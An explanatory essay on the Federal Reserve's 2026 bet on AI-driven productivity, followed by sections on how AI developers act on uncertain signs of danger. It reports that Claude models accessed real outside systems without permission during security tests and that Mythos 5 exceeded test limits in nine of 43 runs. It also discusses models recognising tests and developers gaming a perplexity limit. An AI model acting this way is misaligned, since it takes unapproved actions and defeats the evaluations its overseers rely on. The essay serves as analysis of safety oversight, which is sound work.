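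His evidence that 2026 is more like 1999 included a shortage of heating and cooling technicians in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where data centres needed them, and rising farmland prices. These are anecdotes, as Greenspan's were, but other evidence supports them. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data-centre plans and that demand from AI was raising prices for chips, software, construction labour, electricity and water. Warsh himself reported in August that business investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had grown around 9% in a year. He thought AI probably accounted for more than half of the year's growth in capital spending.

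If the boom lasts, it will probably also raise the neutral interest rate. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, warned in February that AI might raise demand before it raised supply and so keep upward pressure on prices. A model that the New York Fed's president, John Williams, helped develop puts the neutral real rate in 2000 above 3.5%, one percentage point higher than before the internet boom. Governor Michael Barr said in September that tariffs, energy prices and AI investment were together a major obstacle to bringing inflation back to target, according to *Kevin Warsh is about to raise rates* (Hong, 2026).

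Goolsbee's argument is the best reply to Warsh because it does not require anyone to doubt the technology. On this view, someone who is certain that AI will transform productivity should want higher rates now. But the argument doesn't establish how much higher, and AI may account for only a small part of the inflation. Hong cites the economist Torsten Slok's comparison of two Federal Reserve estimates. The St. Louis Fed attributes nearly all of the excess inflation to supply shocks, while the San Francisco Fed attributes roughly equal shares to demand and supply. Raising rates does not make oil cheaper or remove tariffs, and it affects house buyers before it affects cash-rich technology companies.

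### What the productivity figures show

Published productivity growth was weak in 1996 but is strong now. The table gives average annual growth in output per hour outside farming. Most figures come from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The three-year average comes from Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*.

| Period | Growth (% a year) |
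|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Three years to mid-2026 | about 2.4 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Nonfarm business productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the latest quarter, revised up from a first estimate of 3.6%. The revision raised growth over the year from the 2.1% reported in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) to 2.4%.

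The rise in productivity growth may be due to chance. The recent three-year average is 0.9 points above the 1.5% of the 2010s, but such averages vary by about 0.9 points through chance alone. If the trend had not changed, a gap this large would still appear about one time in six. The recent rate is also close to the average since 1947, so the 2010s may have been the unusual period.

Kahn and Rich's method, which adds pay and consumer spending to the productivity data, gives mixed results in 2026. Consumer spending grew by more than 2% after inflation in the year to the summer while hours worked barely changed, which fits a faster productivity trend. But real hourly pay rose by only 0.7%, and the share of output that goes to workers fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Either pay has yet to catch up, as it eventually did in the 1990s, or part of the productivity gain will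 not last.

Even a lasting rise in productivity growth would not show that AI caused it. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Sandy Batten, an economist at the data company Haver Analytics, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023. ChatGPT had come out only weeks earlier, and most companies had not yet adopted AI.

An extra 0.9 points a year for three years adds up to about 2.7%. If people were using AI in 5% of all working hours by the end of that time, those hours would have had to become 54% more productive to account for it. The timing is an even bigger problem. Suppose AI makes an hour of work 25% more productive, and its use spreads from 1% of hours in the first year to 4% in the second and 10% in the third. It then adds about 0.25 points to growth in the first year, 0.75 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Because the effect starts small and builds, it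 can't explain a jump at the beginning of 2023, though it could explain part of the growth in 2025 and 2026.

Causes other than AI fit the early date of the productivity gains better. Warsh has pointed out that many workers changed employers after the pandemic, which he thinks explains why so few are moving now. People who found jobs that suited them better probably also produced more. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, said it was hard to link the gains directly to AI investment, and that companies told her they hadn't seen the productivity yet. She was "bullish" but wanted more evidence that the gains would last. This was the reverse of the 1996 problem, because the gains appeared in the figures but firms could not see them.

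Splitting the total, as Slifman and Corrado did in 1996, would be useful again. The BLS figures already allow a rough version. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. If nonfinancial corporations make up 60% of the total, productivity in the remaining businesses must have fallen by about 1.5% for the overall figure to be 2.4%. That is possible, but a similarly odd result led Greenspan's staff to a measurement error. To connect the gains to AI, economists would need to split the total by how much each industry uses AI, then check whether productivity growth increased most in the heaviest users and whether the increase came after they adopted it.

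For the next interest rate decision, the cause of the productivity growth matters less than whether it continues. Hourly pay rose by 4.2% over the year and productivity by 2.4%, so unit labour cost rose by only 1.8%. If prices are a markup over unit labour cost, as FOMC members believed in the 1990s, inflation should have been about 2%. But in October the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), on which the Federal Reserve bases its 2% target, was 3.8% higher than a year earlier. A better productivity figure might have settled the argument in 1996, but the published figure in 2026 is already good, and inflation is still high because of energy prices, tariffs, wider profit margins and demand from the AI boom.

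### Who is advising the Federal Reserve

Warsh has set up a more formal way of collecting early signs than Greenspan had. In June he announced five task forces, supported by Federal Reserve staff, to review how the institution works. One, on productivity and jobs, is to assess the economic effects of AI and other new technologies. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists the task force's leaders as Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Asha Sharma, an executive vice president at Microsoft; and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. Warsh told Congress in July that there was plenty of talent inside the Federal Reserve but that he also wanted outsiders' views, according to FedScoop.

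All three work for companies that develop or invest in AI. In a letter on 12 August, Raphael Warnock and five other Democratic senators asked Warsh to add people with no financial ties to the industry, including some who represent workers (Senator Warnock's office, 2026). Warsh had defended his choices at a press conference in July, saying he had looked for the best experts, who might disagree with one another, so that each group could have its own "family fight". When Warnock asked him at a hearing whether the group would include an alternative viewpoint, Warsh replied that one member was an academic, meaning Jones.

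The senators' objection is sound, but replacing one interested group with another would not solve the problem. Workers know what AI does to their daily tasks, but they also have jobs to protect. Reports from either group are weak evidence if its members would say much the same thing regardless of the truth.

The conference that Warsh hosted at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November shows how much the value of such reports varies. Max Levchin, chief executive of the lender Affirm, told Warsh of a fivefold gain among the company's engineers and added that the cost of developing new features had fallen by 80%, according to Brown. Both figures describe the same gain, since a job that takes a fifth of the time costs 80% less. They also cover only a small group of workers. If software engineers worked 2% of the country's hours and all of them made the same gain, national productivity would rise by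 about 1.6%, or about half a point a year over three years.

Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, said that twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year before. The figure comes from records rather than impressions, so it is better evidence than most. But Stripe could be winning customers from competitors, and more new businesses do not necessarily mean higher output per hour.

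Erik Wexler's report was the most useful, because his organisation buys AI and does not sell it. Wexler runs Providence, a large non-profit health system. Its tools for transcribing appointments save some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day, but the average saving depends on how many physicians benefit. If one doctor in ten saves three hours in a ten-hour day, the average saving across all doctors is 3%. The saving will raise measured productivity only if the doctors see more patients or their recorded hours fall.

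Andreessen was more cautious than the executives. He expected the economic effect of AI to disappoint both its enthusiasts and those who fear it, because regulation and weak competition hold back change in health care, education and housing. As an investor in AI companies, he could gain from looser rules, so his forecast deserves less of the extra weight normally given to predictions that go against a speaker's interest. Financial ties also kept Jones, who was in the audience, from speaking, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

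The Federal Reserve could learn more from a random sample of firms. Another of the five task forces, the one on the data the Federal Reserve uses, is better placed to arrange this. One of its leaders is Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist known for research with very large data sets (Rugaber, 2026, *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*). Warsh asked all five groups for recommendations by the end of the year but has said that some may be late.

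### What the committee did

In his August speech at the annual conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Warsh said that the task forces' advice would have "no bearing" on current decisions. He separated the long-run question of AI from the immediate problem of inflation and said officials had to be confident that underlying inflation was moving to 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed".

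On 16 September the committee decided that inflation had not met this standard and voted 12–0 to raise the federal funds rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75% to 4% (Federal Reserve, 2026). This was the first rise in three years, and President Trump had wanted lower rates (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). Warsh named strong productivity growth among the signs of a healthy economy that could bear higher rates, and did not offer it as a reason not to raise them (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*).

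Warsh had not given up his theory. In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (2026), the columnist Jonathan Levin calls it a long-run bet made while AI is adding to inflation. Warsh partly accepted the point about inflation during an October visit to Bangkok, when he linked the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure (Almazora, 2026, *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*). But his opening remarks at the November conference covered the risks of job losses and a fall in share prices and left out inflation (AP, 2026).

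On 28 October the committee voted ten to two to leave the rate unchanged. Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted another quarter-point rise. It was the first time since 1992 that a governor and a regional president had dissented in the same direction (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Warsh said the September rise was starting to have some effect and that the committee preferred to wait for more information. The vote came six days before the midterm elections, but, as in 1996, there were ordinary reasons for it. *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (Irwin, 2026) describes a committee that wanted to move gradually.

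The next figures supported the dissenters' case. PCE inflation excluding food and energy rose from 3.1% in September to 3.3% in October, according to ABC News' *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent* (2026). The committee began its last meeting of the year on 8 December and was due to announce its decision the next day. All 93 economists in a Reuters poll expected a rise to between 4% and 4.25%, and International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026) reported that another was likely in early 2027. Some economists thought the committee could wait because petrol prices had been falling for nearly two months, but few supported the cut that Trump was still demanding.

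Warsh's standard resembles a trigger but lacks a number, although he has a suitable one. Over the year to the summer, 54% of the 199 categories in the PCE index rose in price by more than 3%, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. The committee could have said that it would stop raising rates once that share fell below, say, 40%. Warsh refuses to commit to a formula because the factors that matter keep changing. That is a fair objection to a rule that sets the rate automatically, but to set a trigger, the committee only has to say what evidence would change its mind.

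### How 2026 differs from 1996

The table compares the position when Greenspan argued for leaving rates alone with the position before the December 2026 meeting.

| | September 1996 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | about 3% | 3.7% |
| Core inflation | steady or falling | rising on the PCE measure |
| Policy rate | 5.25% | 3.75% to 4% |
| Real rate | about 2¼% | about ¼% |
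| Unemployment | 5.1% | about 4.1% |
| Published productivity growth | 0.9% a year, 1989–95 | 2.3% a year since late 2019 |
| What believers in the shift wanted | no rise | lower rates |

The most important difference between 1996 and 2026 is the real interest rate. Waiting carried little risk in 1996 because policy was already fairly tight. In 2026 the policy rate barely exceeds inflation, so waiting still encourages borrowing. The gap between the two years is smaller if the real rate is calculated with core consumer price inflation, which Warsh put at about 2.4% in September. By that measure the real rate is about 1½%, still well below the 1996 level.

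Inflation is also rising, unlike in the late 1990s. Consumer price inflation fell from above 3% in late 1996 to 1.7% by the end of 1997, but it reached 4.2% in May 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's analysis, productivity is improving, but copying Greenspan's patience could repeat the mistake of 2021, when the Federal Reserve waited for inflation to fade and it reached 9.1% in June 2022. Inflation has been above target for more than five years, so another such mistake could persuade the public that it will stay high, which would make it much harder to bring down.

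Investors are already counting on the gains more than they were in 1996. Profits at S&P 500 companies grew by more than 20% in the year to August, and Warsh said that expectations of further growth were "quite high". Seven technology companies make up about a third of the index's value, by Smith's count. Share prices had begun to falter by December as investors wondered whether AI spending would pay off. High share prices suggest that people are spending in anticipation of the gains, which is Goolsbee's reason for raising rates, but they don't show that the shift is real.

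Greenspan's informants were not neutral either, and one of them sold computer systems to steel mills. But many came from firms that bought technology, and regional presidents added reports from their districts, including complaints. Greenspan then had the Board's economists test the figures. Warsh still has regional presidents and Board economists to draw on, and they provided some of the most useful evidence in 2026, including Daly's report that companies could not yet see the gains.

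These differences raise the probability of a boom needed to justify acting on the suspicion. In 1996 acting meant leaving a fairly high rate alone, while in 2026 it would mean cutting a low one. If a false alarm now does three times as much harm as a late response, the threshold is 75%, so an official could think a lasting AI productivity boom is more likely than not and still vote to raise rates. That calculation assumes a real boom calls for lower rates. If Goolsbee is right, a boom that everyone expects calls for higher rates at first, and even certainty about the boom would not justify a cut.

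## Measures taken on signs of AI risk before proof

The Federal Reserve can check its theory about AI against a new inflation figure every month, but AI companies have no such figure for the dangers of their own products. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times had to decide whether a new model needed stronger protections, and they acted before they knew whether the danger was real. They worry about misuse, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

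### Early signs and hard evidence

Much of the early evidence comes from capability tests, which compare a model's results on a set of tasks with those of people. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced models, summarizes many such results as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

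Incidents during testing are more worrying because they involve models doing things nobody asked them to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into real outside systems without permission during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. These cases are ambiguous, since a model that believes its surroundings are fake may behave differently when it knows they are real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

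Employees see new models before the public does, so their warnings are another early sign. Forecasts are a fourth sign, and recent ones have often been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she already felt that this was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

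Hard evidence would be either injuries or losses that investigators can trace to an AI model, or tests that reliably rule a danger out. Injuries and losses come too late for anyone who wanted to prevent them, so a developer that wants proof in advance needs the tests.

### Why tests struggle to rule a danger out

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't. The testers may have given poor instructions or too few attempts, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

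Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts, the records of what a model did, and found three of the four break-ins, a rate of one per 47,000 transcripts. A tester who ran 1,000 tests would have a 98% chance of missing behaviour that rare, and would need about 141,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The fourth incident occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, in transcripts from its own files that its first search had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

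Tests also become less informative as models improve. In March METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do most of the tasks, and few of the rest were long enough to show its limit. In June METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

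METR then built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The report's full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is the amount of human work that testing requires. If three people each attempt 50 tasks that take 27 hours, they spend a total of 4,050 hours, or about two working years. At that rate of doubling, a test suite with the same number of tasks would need twice as much human work less than four months later.

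Work without a checkable answer is harder still to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models had nonetheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks within a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. That is a serious gap in measurement, because a model would need to be able to choose research directions to run AI research by itself.

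### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting the proof

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

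They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its training methods. That main reason weakens as models improve. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one (10% likely), is inclined to (10%) and gets past the company's monitoring (50%). The combined risk is 0.5%. If better models raise the first probability to 80% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 4%.

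The reviewers also doubted that their methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and expects METR to agree with Anthropic 90% of the time if the risk is low and 70% of the time if it is high. METR's agreement should then lower the official's estimate only to about 8%. Anthropic's report listed similar worries, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

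The same thing had happened with the company's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. The report's evidence included a small survey of employees, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's confidence came from other sources, including its own tests of the model after release.

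By November even the early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research was in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their 2024–25 rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range is wide enough for readers to reasonably disagree about whether a company has passed any limit near a doubling. Anthropic had also revised the threshold in its August report, so it changed while people were disputing whether the models had crossed it.

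METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The motive is reasonable, but without that evidence outsiders can't settle the argument and have to rely on METR's word.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

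On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help a person with a basic technical education obtain or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The sign came from tests, including one in which groups of eight to ten people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. With groups that small, a few unusually able people could account for part of the difference, and having a written plan is far from having a weapon. Anthropic said that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but that it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

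Anthropic therefore treated a failure to rule out the danger as enough to act on. When tests are too weak to settle the question, a company that has to rule the danger out will act, while one that waits for proof will do nothing.

The protections included classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. In tests Anthropic had published that January, an early version of the classifiers cut the success rate of automated attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, but needed about 24% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Those 3,800 extra refusals per million requests are a real nuisance for some users, but a small drawback for protection against a biological attack. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that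 make up a trained model.

Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. A company can switch off a filter in a day, but it can't take back dangerous instructions a model has already given or retrieve stolen weights.

Nobody has shown publicly whether Opus 4 needed the protections. The question soon stopped mattering in practice, because Anthropic applied the same level of protection to stronger models over the following months. That October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of catastrophic misaligned actions by the models the company had deployed that summer at "very low, but not fully negligible". It covered what models might do of their own accord, which the weapons filters were not meant to prevent.

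### ChatGPT agent

Eight weeks after the release of Opus 4, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. A model met that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was taking a precautionary approach.

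In June 2025 OpenAI had warned that it expected its coming models to reach the High level in biology, so it had begun building safeguards before it had a model that might need them. The launched model was trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI also used automatic monitors to flag conversations about biology for closer checks, and penalized accounts that broke the rules. These measures mainly burdened legitimate biologists, whose ordinary questions can look like dangerous ones. OpenAI planned a separate route of access for trusted institutions. Like Anthropic, it could loosen its safeguards later.

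In August 2025 OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification, again without definitive evidence. The two companies' decisions are weaker evidence that the danger was close than two independent judgements would be. Both companies tested for similar skills and drew on a small community of specialists, and Anthropic had announced its decision eight weeks before OpenAI made its own.

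Precautions like these also make it hard to check whether they were needed. If no attack follows, the filters may have worked, or there may have been nothing to stop. The same uncertainty followed the Y2K repairs, when New Year 2000 passed quietly. A company could learn more from the attempts its monitors catch. If many people try to get weapons information and most give up when the model refuses, the filters are probably having an effect. Few attempts, or attempts only by curious students, would suggest that the danger was smaller than the company feared.

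### One model in two versions

By 2026 Anthropic was releasing its strongest model under two names, both described in its November announcement of version 5.2. Claude Fable is available to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model, available to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that apply for it.

The sign of risk was the model's skill at security work. Security teams find weaknesses in their own software with largely the same methods attackers use, so a filter that blocks attackers also blocks defenders. It was still unproven how much damage ordinary users would do with an unfiltered model. The company avoided setting a single policy for everyone by offering two versions, one that refuses some of ordinary users' requests and one for defenders who apply. Applying takes time, and small teams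 are less likely to qualify than large companies.

Restriction is easier to reverse than release. Anthropic can open Mythos to more users next month, but if it had given everyone the unfiltered version, it could not take back what attackers had learned from it. Restriction gives defenders time to repair their systems, but only until someone else offers an equally strong model without filters.

The British test showed a limit of this arrangement. Fable's safeguards are mainly meant to prevent misuse, and Anthropic vets Mythos users for the same reason. But in that test, Mythos 5 took actions that its users, who worked for a government safety institute, had not approved. Vetting users does not prevent a model from taking unapproved actions on its own.

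According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The UK institute stopped giving models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Both steps are easy to undo, but it is less clear that the companies can tell when to undo them. Cotra points out that no one has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. In September, METR's president told senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

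### A request for the means to slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors that don't. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies sent the US government a letter asking for help with that problem. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171.

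*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that its signers' companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It acknowledged that the size of the speedup was hard to predict. It asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

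Research on how to verify what AI companies are doing is a cheap way to respond to an uncertain sign of danger. If the danger turns out to be small, the research will have cost some money, and nobody has to use the resulting tools. If the danger is real and the tools don't exist, governments will have to invent them in a hurry. But the tools carry some risk, because a government could also use them to check and limit AI developers for other reasons.

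The letter's 1,171 signatures amount to far fewer than 1,171 independent observations, because many signers had seen the same unreleased models and colleagues talk to one another. Company leaders signed too, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Their support is stronger evidence than the number of signatures, because these executives see the most detailed internal data and would lose business if a slowdown affected only their own companies.

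### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei moved from asking for tools to asking for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up with the models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, responded favourably. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring the leading developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

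The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same job faster. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to the industry newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). It also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay.

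The table compares the waits with how fast the field is moving, using METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

| Wait | Growth in the time horizon over the same period | Share of a 75-day gap between models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 19% |
| 60 days | 46% | 80% |
| 90 days | 77% | 120% |

A 14-day wait would thus slow things only a little. With a 90-day wait, a company that kept releasing models at that rate would have its next model ready before the last one was allowed to help. But the law would slow things less than this suggests, because it would cover only models much stronger than their predecessors, and older models could keep helping in the meantime.

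Whether even 90 days is long enough depends on what a company does during the wait. Anthropic took seven months to find the break-in of January 2026, so a 90-day wait would have ended long before anyone noticed it. But the transcript was already available, and the later search covered 481 million transcripts. Requiring developers to do such a search before the wait ends would be more useful than adding days with no set task.

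Anthropic's own delay sets it back, so it is better evidence of sincerity than the essay, though the setback may be small. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, but the company also published its results on lattice cryptography that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. The company can't recover the lost weeks, but it can drop its rule whenever it likes, which gives competitors little reason to follow. The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 it wants for everyone probably reflects how long it thinks it can wait alone.

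### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control, often by keeping smaller rivals out.

The charge has some basis. If the assessments and outside tests cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in sales would hardly notice, but a start-up with $100 million would spend a fifth of its revenue on them. Anthropic was also ahead when Amodei made his proposal, and a rule that slows everyone tends to protect the leader. The support of rival chief executives doesn't refute Sacks's charge, because all the large companies would gain if it became harder to join them.

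But the waiting period would most affect companies whose models are strong enough to improve the next generation, including Anthropic. A legislator who accepted the danger but worried about regulatory capture could exempt small developers by applying the rules only above a certain level of capability or spending. Suspected self-interest is a good reason to discount Amodei's testimony, but it does not apply to the estimates by METR, which does not sell AI models, although METR depended on Anthropic for much of its data.

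In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected to the September essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. On this view, Amodei's interests make outside regulation more necessary, the opposite of Sacks's conclusion.

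### The dispute over a yardstick

Any agreement to slow down needs a way to measure how far each company has gone. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Each limit would be a trigger in the sense used earlier.

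Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each time from four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss.

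The measure is useful because it is a single number that developers already record, and it has fallen steadily as models have improved. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. OpenAI also published its own results, which gave its competitors a clearer picture of where it stood.

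Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December, sharing the company's loss curve and offering to work together. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and as a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

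A simple example supports the objection about gaming. If the official test is half ordinary prose, on which a model has a perplexity of 8, and half computer code, on which it has 2, the combined figure is the square root of 8 × 2, which is 4. The developer then trains more on code and less on prose, so that perplexity falls to 1.5 on code and rises to 10.7 on prose. The combined figure is still 4, although the model is now better at programming, which matters a great deal for automating AI research. Companies normally want to score well on tests, but a limit would give them a reason to do worse. Separate limits for each kind of text would close this loophole but leave others, such as building a weak model for the test and a strong one for use.

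Measurements can partly show how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of capability tests rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If this also applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A year's progress would then take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34. The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put the money into other stages.

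This is the most troubling part of Kaplan's case, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed reinforcement learning after the incidents of 2026, and a limit on perplexity alone would give them a reason to speed it up again. Kaplan works for a competitor, and a company's view of any limit may depend on its own strengths, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him. In any case, Pachocki had proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements.

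Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measuring the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measures track the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they are harder to define, since two companies could count the same research differently. Only people inside the company can collect them. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations the same access as its own risk assessors to check the figures.

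## Which lessons of these cases hold for AI risk

Outside evaluators may one day measure the dangers of AI well, but governments have to decide on rules before then. Researchers disagree about whether governments should act now, gather better evidence first, or settle in advance what evidence would make them act.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments, describes an evidence dilemma. It warns that governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer, which those rules don't count. But waiting is also risky, because a major law usually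 takes years to draft and bring into force, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month.

Bengio and colleagues take no side and recommend no policy, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating makes the evidence harder to get. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers work and what they record. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the evidence.

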